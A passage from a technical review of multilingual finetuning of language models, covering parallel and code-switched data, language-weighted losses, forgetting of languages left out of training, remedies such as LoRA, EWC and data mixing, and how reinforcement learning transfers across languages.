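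Much of the apparent conflict with Dhaliwal and colleagues comes from different baselines. Sant and colleagues' single-language runs show losses relative to the starting model, whereas the win rates above compare two finetunes with each other. The two experiments agree on whether a mixture beats English alone, which is the question they both address.

The starting models also differ. Salamandra, like the models in *Donors and Recipients*, already followed instructions, whereas those of Dhaliwal and colleagues had no post-training. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (Asano, Baek and Yamasaki, 2026) shows how much a model without post-training can gain. Before finetuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 34.4% in English and 27.4% in Japanese on Belebele, a four-option reading test where guessing gives 25%. After finetuning on English and Japanese, it scored about 83% and 70%. Gains of over 40 points can easily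 hide some damage to a language. The difference in starting models is therefore the most plausible reason losses are rare in one set of experiments and common in the other, though nobody has varied the starting model alone to check.

The use of LoRA explains less. *Donors and Recipients* found almost the same average effect with full finetuning, and Sant and colleagues' best model, trained on all eight languages, also used LoRA. The LoRA variant may affect what a model forgets. *Which LoRA?* (2026) found no significant difference between variants in how well models learned a new language, but VeRA preserved English less well than the others.

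Dhaliwal and colleagues tested each model only on the task it was finetuned on, so their findings can't show whether multilingual data prevents losses on other tasks.

### More languages or more examples

Adding parallel data keeps the English data constant but makes the training set larger. English plus Swahili has twice as many examples as English alone, and a ten-language mixture has ten times as many. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained in batches of 512 examples for at most six passes through the data. For tool calls, that comes to about 35 weight updates with English alone and about 350 with ten languages. They considered six passes enough for every run to converge, but they did not train an English-only model on twice as many English problems or on paraphrases of the original ones.

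The way they chose the final version of each model may also favour the mixtures. From each run they kept the version with the best average validation score in the languages it was trained on. The English-only model was therefore chosen by its English score alone, and an earlier or later version might have been better in Swahili.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of multilingual data matters. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) kept the number of languages fixed and increased this data to as many as 75,000 examples. Maths benefited much more than other tasks did.

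Asano and colleagues, by contrast, kept the total at 200,000 examples while varying the languages. With ordinary data, in which each example is in a single language, training on English and Japanese gave an average Belebele score of 74.4% across English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Dividing the examples among all four languages gave 73.5%. The Korean score was 69.4% with no Korean data and 68.7% with 50,000 Korean examples. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the extra languages brought no measurable benefit. However, all four languages have plenty of digital text and the experiment had no English-only model, so it doesn't show that a language like Swahili would gain nothing under a fixed total.

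Sant and colleagues held data size constant and got a result that suggests the opposite. In federated learning, participants who can't share their data train separately, and a server repeatedly averages their models' weights. With one language per participant, the averaged model had a mean score of 0.203. When each participant instead kept 15% of its data in one language and drew the rest from a mixture, the mean rose to 0.221. Scores rose 16% for Serbian, Croatian and Basque as a group and 5% for the higher-resource group. But training on mixed data also took 6.8 times as many steps before the model stopped improving.

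The evidence that variety itself improves finetuning is therefore weaker than the evidence that adding translations helps. A developer who can train for longer may not mind whether the variety or the extra training is responsible. Sant and colleagues' model for all eight languages took more than nine times as many training steps as the English one. Its advantage may also be somewhat inflated, because they split the data separately in each language, so translations of many test questions could have ended up in the training set.

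### When the answers differ between languages

Parallel data also has the advantage that correct answers are distributed identically in every language, which is often not true of data from real users. If a shop's French reviews are mostly favourable and its German ones mostly unfavourable, a model can predict the ratings fairly well just by recognising the language.

Jung and van der Plas (2024) created this situation deliberately in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*. They finetuned multilingual BERT, an older model for analysing text, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages. In the skewed training set, 33.3% of the French, Spanish and Japanese reviews had five stars and 6.6% had one star. The German, English and Chinese reviews had the opposite proportions. Each rating and each language was equally common overall,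 so the imbalance was visible only when ratings were counted within each language.

The test set was balanced, with five stars on 20% of the reviews in every language. But the model gave five stars to 25.8% of the French, Spanish and Japanese reviews and to only 14.7% of the others. Its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 58.0% after training on the same amount of balanced data. A simple classifier could identify a review's language from the model's internal activity 84.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% after balanced training. Words that had been irrelevant to the rating began to count for or against it, depending on their language.

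Their remedy gives each training example a weight according to its label c and its language l:

w(c, l) = n(l) / (C × n(c, l))

where n(l) is the number of examples in the language, n(c, l) is the number of those with that label, and C is the number of labels. A five-star French review gets a weight of 1 / (5 × 0.333) = 0.6 and a one-star French review gets 1 / (5 × 0.066) ≈ 3, so that all five ratings count equally within French. The usual class weights, which pool all the languages, would equal 1 for every rating here and change nothing.

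The new weights raised accuracy to 56.9%, recovering a little over half of the loss. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another in English and French, the skew lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.3%, and the weights raised it to 79.5%. Weighting makes the few one-star French reviews count for more, but it can't add the variety that a larger number of them would have had. If a language has no examples of some label, the formula divides by zero.

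### Several languages in one example

Bilingual people often switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Finetuning on artificial code-switched text might encourage a model to treat words from different languages alike. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) traces the method to 2020 work by Qin and colleagues, which improved cross-lingual transfer on five tasks and in 19 languages.

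Nagar, Khvatskii and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, report some of the largest gains. They finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on common-sense questions in a mixture of Hindi and English, and controlled the mixing with an index:

index = 100% × (1 − words in the more frequent language / all words that belong to either language)

A question with seven English words and three Hindi ones has an index of 30%. When the index was between 16.7% and 30%, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 85.6% in Hindi and from 78.0% to 90.4% in English.

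The 12-point gain in English suggests that the model was also learning the task itself. Finetuning on plain Hindi translations might have worked equally well, but Nagar and colleagues had not yet made that comparison. They find moderate mixing best, though the ranking is uncertain because results in the low-mixing condition varied by about 15 points between test runs.

Asano and colleagues compared ordinary multilingual data with the same number of code-switched examples, whose sentences alternate between languages. With four languages, code-switching raised Gemma-2-2B's average score by 4.6 points on Belebele and 1.7 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. With only English and one other language, the Belebele gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Gains were smaller and less consistent for a second model, Qwen2-1.5B.

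However, the ordinary data may have been an unusually weak baseline. The paper describes it as all the English examples, then all the Japanese, Korean and Chinese ones in turn. If training followed that order, the model could have forgotten some English by the end. English should then have gained most from code-switching and Chinese least, but their gains were nearly equal, at 4.9 and 4.4 points. A shuffled baseline would give a clearer answer.

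Code-switching may also suit some language pairs better than others. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that code-switching generally helped models of English and Dutch, which share many words, but models of English and Chinese did worse with it than with ordinary bilingual data. English and Chinese also had the smallest gain of any pair in Asano and colleagues' experiment.

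### Giving the weakest language more weight

All these remedies change the data. A developer can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) is an early application of this idea to languages. Each language l has a weight q(l), and the training program repeatedly updates it using the language's current error E(l):

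q(l) ← q(l) × exp(η E(l)), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1

where η sets the speed of the change. Languages with high error gain weight and thus have more influence on the model.

This can go wrong because errors in different languages are not always comparable. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, finetuned two speech recognition models on several sets of languages. Longer recordings produce higher training error. Spanish had many of them, so group DRO gave it a large weight, even though it was one of the languages the models recognised best. In all 14 settings, group DRO raised the average rate of wrong characters compared with ordinary finetuning, and in seven it also raised the rate for the worst language.

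The weights also compound. Suppose two languages start with equal weights, their errors stay at 2 and 1 because one is inherently harder to predict, and η is 0.1. After 50 updates, the harder language has over 99% of the weight, and the other has almost no effect on training. Bartelds and colleagues therefore divide the error in the update by q(l) + α, where α is a small constant, so that a language gains weight more slowly the more it already has. With α = 0.1 in this example, the weights settle at 70% and 30%. They also use batches with equal amounts of audio.

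With both changes, the worst-performing language improved in every setting compared with ordinary finetuning, and the average improved in 13 of 14. The largest drop in error rate was for Cantonese, from 97.2% to 51.4%. In the remaining setting, the average error rate rose slightly, from 17.0% to 17.7%. However, speech recognition differs from finetuning a language model on text, and some of these languages had started from near-total failure.

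Favoring one language throughout training is also a problem because the weakest language can change. Liao, Chen and Ji (2026), in *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving*, trained small models from scratch on English, Dutch and Chinese. Average error was lowest when half of the training data was Chinese, but English then became the weakest language. Adjusting each language's share during training according to its current error reduced the gap between the best and worst languages from 0.389 to 0.253 but raised the average error by 0.015. They measured error per byte, and a Chinese character takes about three bytes. Measured per character, Chinese would still have been the weakest language by far, so which language needs protection depends on the unit of measurement.

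Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, used adaptive sampling just before finetuning. They first trained XLM-R, a model for analysing text, to represent translated sentences similarly, a step called realignment. Then they finetuned it on English data alone and tested it on three language-analysis tasks. During realignment, one version drew equally on all the languages and another drew more on those that were still poorly aligned with English. The scores are averages over the tasks:

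| Language group | No realignment | Equal sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-resource | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Middle | 77.5 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Lower-resource, in pretraining data | 55.0 | 55.9 | 55.7 |
| Lower-resource, not in pretraining data | 43.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Most of the benefit came from realignment, which added more than nine points for languages absent from XLM-R's pretraining data and lowered scores for the higher-resource languages by slightly under one point. Adaptive sampling added 1.4 points for the unseen languages and recovered about half of the middle group's loss. On Gemma 2 9B, a larger model that generates text, adaptive sampling beat equal sampling in only 51% of comparisons.

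## When a model loses languages left out of the finetuning data

The methods above need data in the languages a developer wants to help. But a model may handle a hundred languages, and most finetuning sets contain only a handful. Forgetting is a decline in an ability that the model had before finetuning and that the finetuning data did not exercise, in this case the ability to use a left-out language.

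A lower Tamil score after finetuning on English can have two causes. The model may have become worse at understanding or writing Tamil, or it may have kept that ability but picked up a habit that lowers its score, such as answering in English or omitting the final line that the scoring program reads. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. An answer in English fails a user who asked in Tamil whatever the cause, but a habit is often easy to correct because the model doesn't have to relearn the language.

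### A test that separates ability from habit

A developer can test both models twice, once in the usual way and once in a way that prevents the habit from showing. The second test might give the instructions in Tamil, ask only for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or block words from other languages while the model writes. Let S₁ and F₁ be the scores of the starting and finetuned models on the usual test, and S₂ and F₂ their scores on the second. The part of the loss due to habit is then roughly

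(S₁ − F₁) − (S₂ − F₂)

Suppose the Tamil score falls from 60 to 35 on the usual test but only from 61 to 58 on the second. The second test shows a loss of only 3 points, so habit accounts for the other 22 points lost on the usual test. The starting model needs a score on the second test too, because a new format can make questions easier or harder for any model.

If the score stays low on the second test, the developer can train the finetuned model briefly on a few hundred Tamil examples and test it on different questions. A similar model that never learned Tamil should get the same training and test. If the finetuned model improves much faster, it must have retained a good deal of its Tamil.

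Blocking word pieces from other languages is a realistic way to keep a model in the right one. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching into the wrong language. The most probable word piece was in the wrong language 56.74% of the time, but at least one of the top three was in the right language 99.29% of the time. Blocking can therefore let the model continue in the right language, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

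Experiments on small models suggest that finetuning changes what a model tends to produce long before it removes the model's underlying abilities. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be expanded in several ways, then finetuned them on text that used only some of those ways (three of six, for example). The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms, but their ability to interpret them in context declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on bilingual text and finetuned on one of the two languages showed a similar delay.

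The deleted forms disappeared from the output after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the model's understanding declined after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. A model that has only just stopped answering in a language can probably still understand it, but may lose that ability after much longer training.

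Forgetting can partly reverse on its own. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then finetuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. Their explanation is that early finetuning shifts the model's internal states together towards the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, which hides the facts about group A without erasing them. An English-only finetune also draws its answers from one part of the vocabulary, so it might hide Tamil in the same way, but these experiments tested facts rather than languages.

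### Forgetting in translation

A model that handles n languages can translate in n(n − 1) directions, so a developer can leave a language out in several ways. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) used this variety to study when forgetting occurs. They finetuned two versions of the translation-only model M2M-124 (175 million and 615 million weights). They also finetuned three instruction-following models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 billion). Each training example paired an English sentence with its translation.

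| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 117,000 | 54 million |
| Languages paired with English | Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian, Chinese | Javanese, Malay, Tagalog |
| Languages left out | Hebrew, Japanese, Ukrainian | Indonesian |
| Unseen pair, for example | German to Czech | Javanese to Malay |
| Unseen source, for example | Hebrew to English | Indonesian to English |
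| Unseen target, for example | English to Hebrew | English to Indonesian |

In an unseen pair, both languages are in the training data but are never paired with each other. An unseen source or target is a language absent from the data, while the other language in the translation is present. Liu and Niehues did not pursue directions between two absent languages, such as Hebrew to Japanese, because preliminary experiments had consistently shown severe damage in those directions.

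Finetuning on English-paired data can harm translation most between languages that the data never pairs directly, even though the model has practised both. Every German sentence in the data comes with an English translation, so the model can learn to produce English whenever the input is German, whatever language the instruction specifies. To translate German into Czech, it must then override that false association. English input isn't tied to a single output language, because the data includes translations from English into all the others.

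Llama shows the effect clearly. The scores below come from COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Higher scores mean better translations. Liu and Niehues finetuned Llama on the smaller dataset, with instructions either in English or in the target language.

| Directions | Starting model | English instructions | Target-language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
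| Unseen source | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Unseen target | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Unseen pair | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

Translation into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian improved even though the finetuning data included none of them. Only unseen language pairs got worse, by 6.6 points, largely because the model often wrote in the wrong language. The share of translations in the requested language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. With instructions in the target language, the share was 82.0%, and the loss became a gain of 7.1 points.

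This comparison does not meet the test described above, because it involves two separate finetunes. It shows that the same sentence pairs don't always cause the loss, but it can't show how well the model finetuned with English instructions could still translate German into Czech.

Apart from Llama's unseen pairs, the smaller dataset caused little forgetting. The larger one caused much more, and the translation-only models' scores on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell almost to zero in some directions. The two datasets also differ in languages and quality, so Liu and Niehues took samples of different sizes from the larger one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores barely changed. With 120,000, forgetting began to appear, especially for unseen target languages, and with 1.2 million it was severe.

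Larger models forgot less. The 615-million-weight M2M-124 forgot in fewer translation directions than the smaller version, and the 7-billion-weight Qwen forgot much less than the 0.5-billion-weight one. Forgetting therefore depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model. More data usually also means more weight updates, so longer training may cause some of the forgetting, as the slow decline that Luo and colleagues observed suggests.

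### A missed gain in Indonesian

M2M-124 is told which language to write by a special language token, a marker placed before the sentence. If finetuning never uses the Indonesian token, the model can stop responding to it properly. Written instructions may generalise better, since "Translate into Indonesian" resembles the instructions for other languages. To test this, Liu and Niehues finetuned the smallest Qwen model both ways and tested translation into Indonesian, the language left out:

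| Direction and measure | Starting model | Written instructions | Language tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian, COMET | 71.6 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
| English to Indonesian, BLEU | 11.8 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Mean of all four directions, COMET | 64.0 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| Mean of all four directions, BLEU | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

Finetuning with written instructions gave a score of 80.9 for translating English into Indonesian, and finetuning with language tokens gave 72.1. The paper says that performance "degrades" from the first score to the second, but the finetune with language tokens still gained 0.5 points over the starting model. By this measure, the model did not forget how to translate English into Indonesian.

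The losses in the other three directions, from Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, are real. Their average COMET score, calculated from the table, fell from about 61.5 to 60.1 with written instructions and to 57.2 with tokens. Their average BLEU score fell from about 6.7 to 2.7 and 2.3, respectively. All three languages appeared in training only with English, so a false link would affect them but not English.

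The steep fall in BLEU also fits that explanation. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) notes that COMET does not penalise output in the wrong language and may score it highly. A model that wrote English instead of Indonesian could therefore lose most of its BLEU score but little of its COMET score. Checking the output language would show whether this happened.

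### Whether LoRA protects left-out languages

LoRA and full finetuning caused comparable forgetting in Liu and Niehues's experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They used rank 8 and applied LoRA throughout the network because adapting fewer parts had given worse translations in the trained directions. Llama also became worse at translating language pairs left out of the finetuning data when it was finetuned with LoRA.

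Some other experiments favour LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) finetuned BERT on a series of language tasks. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full finetuning and 0.6 under LoRA. However, LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The experiment measured forgetting of tasks rather than languages, and *Which LoRA?* checked forgetting only in English.

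*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports no forgetting in held-out languages after training a 200-language translation model with LoRA. But the training used reinforcement learning and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and either of these could explain the result.

A wider check of left-out languages gave mostly reassuring but uncertain results. In *PATMT2*, Su and Cheng (2026) used LoRA to adapt a 7-billion-parameter translation model to patents in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Given one sentence in each of 38 other languages, the model translated 34 correctly and fluently, including those in Khmer, Burmese and Gujarati. It repeated one word 1,949 times in Tamil, also fell into loops in Tibetan and Mongolian, and translated its own instructions instead of the sentence for Uyghur. A program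 that checked only for a non-empty answer would have missed all four failures.

Su and Cheng tested only one sentence per language, which can reveal a failure but not how common it is. They also could not separate the effect of finetuning from weaknesses in the starting model. An incidental result suggests that some of the ability survived finetuning. When they compressed the finetuned model by rounding its weights to four bits, one method restored three of the four failed languages but made Gujarati fail. Rounding adds no knowledge of a language, so the model must already have been close to producing those translations.

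### The Greek finetunes

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, finetuned mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, and concluded that "almost nothing the fine-tune appeared to forget was actually forgotten". Such models pass each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. The main finetuning corpus had about 118,000 examples, half with written-out reasoning.

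Their clearest evidence comes from asking the same questions in another way. All 12 finetunes they had compared on common-sense questions scored below the starting model, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked for only the letter of the answer, the finetunes led by 1.7 points. By the calculation above, habit accounted for the whole loss. They also gave the starting model the letter-only test, which makes this comparison stronger than one between two finetunes.

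In a second case, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS left out the requested answer line on 70% of Greek questions after finetuning, and its average on nine general Greek tests fell from 61.2 to 53.9. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then added examples of how to finish an answer, which made up 2% of the mixture. The share of Greek questions missing the line fell to 26%, and the Greek average rose to 58.0. The average on five English tests, which had fallen from 75.7 to 68.0, rose to 76.7. Such a small share of examples is unlikely to have taught the model much Greek or general knowledge, so most of the damage was probably to its habit of answering properly.

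The case that nothing else was lost is weaker, because it relies on averages. The results for the four released models are:

| Model | Greek average | English average | Largest fall on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 75.7 → 75.6 | 85.1 → 85.2 | TruthfulQA in Greek, −2.6 |
| Gpt-OSS, after the repair | 61.2 → 58.0 | 75.7 → 76.7 | MMLU in Greek, −10.1 |
| NemotronH | 48.6 → 52.4 | 78.4 → 76.4 | MMLU in English, −9.4 |
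| Nemotron-3.5 | 57.5 → 59.2 | 82.0 → 80.9 | MMLU in English, −6.1 |

Gpt-OSS's 11.4-point rise on HellaSwag in English masks a 5.0-point fall on MMLU, the English knowledge test. These tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and require no written reply, so a missing answer line can't directly explain the falls. Three of the four models may therefore have lost some knowledge, or at least some ability to use it in this kind of test.

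Chance variation between training runs also makes losses hard to detect. Three finetunes of Qwen that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial LoRA values and the order of the data, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning. The released Qwen model scored 6.9 points below its starting model on a larger set of Greek reasoning questions, a smaller gap than the 7.7-point spread between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore do not count that fall as an effect of their method, but a real loss of several points could also go unnoticed with this much variation.

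Kirouane and Petrocheilos did no full finetuning for comparison, so it is unknown how far their result depends on LoRA. They also applied LoRA to only every third layer of experts, along with the parts that all text passes through, which may have left more of the model unchanged than in Liu and Niehues's experiments. They limit their conclusions to LoRA on mixtures of experts and say low forgetting was to be expected from it.

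LoRA may not be the main reason, though. The corpus was about the size of Liu and Niehues's smaller dataset, and the models had 21 to 36 billion weights in total, several times more than the largest model in that study. Finetuning models that large on so little data would probably cause little forgetting even without LoRA.

The Greek study also didn't test any language left out of the training data. It measured only Greek and English, which were both in the data, and some of the English was included specifically to prevent forgetting. The study is good evidence that an apparent loss can be a change of format, but it doesn't show what happened to these models' Bulgarian or Turkish.

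### Remedies

If a false link between languages causes the trouble, training can try to break it by making the model represent a sentence and its translation alike. Liu and Niehues's earlier *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) alternates ordinary training steps with alignment steps. Each alignment step averages the model's internal activity for a sentence in a middle layer, and then reduces a contrastive loss, which in its usual form is

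−log [exp(sim(s, t) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, v) / τ)]

where s is the average for the sentence, t is the average for its translation, sim measures similarity and τ is a constant. The sum runs over t and the unrelated sentences v in the batch. The loss falls when s moves closer to t and further from the rest.

Alignment helped mainly where the false link had done harm. In the smallest M2M-124 model, ordinary finetuning on the larger dataset lowered COMET for unseen pairs from 60.5 to 53.0, while adding any of three kinds of alignment raised it above 60.5. For unseen targets, the translation-only models still lost more than ten points, since alignment does not teach a model to follow a language token that is missing from the finetuning data. Llama gained only 0.7 points on unseen targets, which had already improved without alignment.

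*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that bringing the representations of different languages closer together in text-analysis models did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks. Aligning only individual words often reduced accuracy. Developers therefore have to measure task accuracy in each language. Instructions in the target language are simpler to try than alignment, and Liu and Niehues recommend starting with them.

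Another approach is to restrict how far important weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ⁰ its starting value, Fᵢ an estimate of its importance for the abilities to be protected, and λ the strength of the protection. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) goes further and freezes such weights entirely. It identifies them from a small sample of the language to be preserved, for example 500 texts.

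Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, compared eleven remedies. In their main experiment, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs and tested three things besides Spanish: translation between German and English, general abilities, and obedience to instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length. These are some of the results:

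| Method | German–English COMET | General abilities | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 87.4 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.6 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| LoRA | 87.6 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Freezing the bottom four layers | 87.5 | 54.3 | 32.5 |
| Selective projection decay | 87.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixing in general data | 87.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
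| Mixing in general data and translation instructions | 87.8 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with differently worded instructions | 87.9 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

Ordinary finetuning hardly affected German, which was not in the data, but German is a well-resourced language that the model already translated well. The model did lose the ability to follow instructions while translating. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protected general abilities best but did almost nothing to preserve this one. Selective projection decay, which pulls weights back towards their starting values when an update seems to be moving them in a harmful direction, preserved more of it. Only adding examples of the instructions to the training data preserved most of the ability, and the benefit disappeared when the test worded the instructions differently. Scholz and colleagues conclude that the model had partly memorised the prompts.

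Mixing data from the languages at risk into the finetuning set can largely prevent their loss. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes extending a 28-language speech recognition system to Ukrainian. After ordinary finetuning, the word error rate rose from 4.09% to 90.34% in Spanish and from 8.68% to 100.6% in Polish, and the system produced Ukrainian for other languages. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) When the finetuning data included 1,000 samples from each original language, error rates in those languages stayed close to their original levels. The Ukrainian error rate was slightly higher, at 17.56% instead of 16.34%.

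That remedy requires samples of every language that needs protecting, and Scholz and colleagues' instruction results suggest that the benefit may not extend far beyond what the mixture contains. Translation into the wrong language may be easier to prevent. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025), the model finetuned on the widest range of languages stopped making that error entirely.

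## Reinforcement learning and losses in particular languages

*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. But it can still do serious damage in particular languages. When Dobler and colleagues trained nine models on generated puzzles, scores on the practised puzzles rose in every language on average, but three of the models lost more than 20 points on hard mathematics after training in certain languages.

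### From rewards to updates

GRPO, as explained earlier, compares each attempt at a problem with the average for its group. If G attempts at problem x earn the rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt yᵢ gets the value

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the sum of Aᵢ × log p(yᵢ | x) over the group, which makes attempts with positive Aᵢ more probable and those with negative Aᵢ less probable.

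The reward can include anything a program can check. In *IRIS*, Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths in English, Hindi and Marathi. They gave 2 points for a correct final answer and less for features such as ending in a whole number, which a wrong answer can also do.

Dobler and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, plus half a point for using the required format and half a point for reasoning in the chosen language. That language was English in one version of the reward and the language of the problem in the other (native reasoning). Wrong answers earned nothing, even if the format and language were right. In preliminary experiments with lower-resource languages, training had sometimes collapsed or taught the model mainly to produce the format.

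Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Swahili problem under the English reward, all in the right format. Two are correct with English reasoning (2 points each), two are correct with Swahili reasoning (1.5 each) and four are wrong (0 each). The average is 0.875, so the values of Aᵢ are +1.125, +0.625 and −0.875 respectively. Both kinds of correct attempt become more probable, but the English ones are reinforced more strongly. If all eight attempts are correct later in training, half with English reasoning and half with Swahili, the average is 1.75 and the Swahili attempts, at −0.25, become less probable even though they are right. Under the native reward, the English attempts would become less probable instead.

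A model can't earn a reward for a language it never uses, so Dobler and colleagues used the native reward only where the starting model already reasoned in the target language in at least 2.5% of its attempts. At that rate, only about 18% of groups of eight attempts would contain one or more in the target language. For all but a few languages, most post-trained models reasoned almost entirely in English, so the native reward was available mainly for models that had only been pretrained.

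### Broad but uneven gains

The average gains from English training given earlier, 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili, came from runs with the English reward. Starting scores averaged 34.6% in English and 17.2% in Swahili, so the gap grew from 17.4 points to 26.0. The model still solved twice as many of these puzzles in Swahili as it had before training, and its Swahili score rose from 50% of its English score to 57%.

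Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points and the English score by 20.4. The gap between them shrank to less than six points, partly because English gained 5.5 points less than it would have from training in English.

How well training in another language can substitute for training in the target language depends on the target. Training in Spanish raised French scores by 24.6 points, one point less than training in French did. The best substitute for Swahili was Telugu, which raised Swahili scores by 20.5 points, nearly 12 points less than training in Swahili did. In the pretrained Qwen models, training on all eleven languages together did almost as well as training in the best substitute, but not as well as training in the target language. This is unsurprising, since each language supplied only about one problem in eleven.

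### Whether it transfers better than SFT

Dobler and colleagues did not run SFT for comparison. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model without post-training. They trained it on translated maths problems in one language at a time. These are some of its MGSM scores, in percent:

| Training | English | German | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Mean of ten languages |
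|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.4 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| SFT in English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT in German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave higher scores on this test in all ten languages, whereas SFT in English slightly lowered scores in Spanish and Swahili. But reinforcement learning in English also widened the gap between English and Swahili from 56.1 points to 76.3, compared with 57.8 after SFT.

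Huang and colleagues measure transfer with a generalisation score, which divides each language's gain by the gain that was still possible, and then averages the results:

(F(L) − S(L)) / (100 − S(L))

Reinforcement learning in English scored an average of 49.1% on this measure. That average includes 61% for English, which gained 22.4 of a possible 36.6 points, and 2% for Swahili, which gained 2.2 of a possible 92.7. A high generalisation score therefore doesn't mean that every language benefits.

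SFT caused larger losses on other tests. On MMath500, a harder maths test, SFT in German lowered the English score from 49.1% to 38.0% and the Spanish score from 36.6% to 30.3%, while reinforcement learning in German raised both to about 62%. On MGPQA-D, a test of scientific reasoning, SFT in English lowered the Chinese score from 20.0% to 5.1%, while reinforcement learning in English raised it to 23.5%. Each MGPQA-D question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 5.1% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the score may reflect its answering habits as much as its scientific ability.

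The MGSM comparison doesn't isolate transfer, because SFT in English raised even the English score by only 1.3 points, compared with 22.4 for reinforcement learning. On MMath500, SFT in English raised the English score from 49.1% to 59.7%, close to the 62.7% after reinforcement learning. It roughly matched reinforcement learning in French and Spanish and scored higher in German, but far lower in Chinese and Japanese. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high. SFT often needs a higher rate, but lowering it somewhat or using better example answers might have narrowed the difference. Similar results on a second starting model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, make it less likely that reinforcement learning's advantage is specific to Qwen, but the SFT recipe could still be responsible for part of it.

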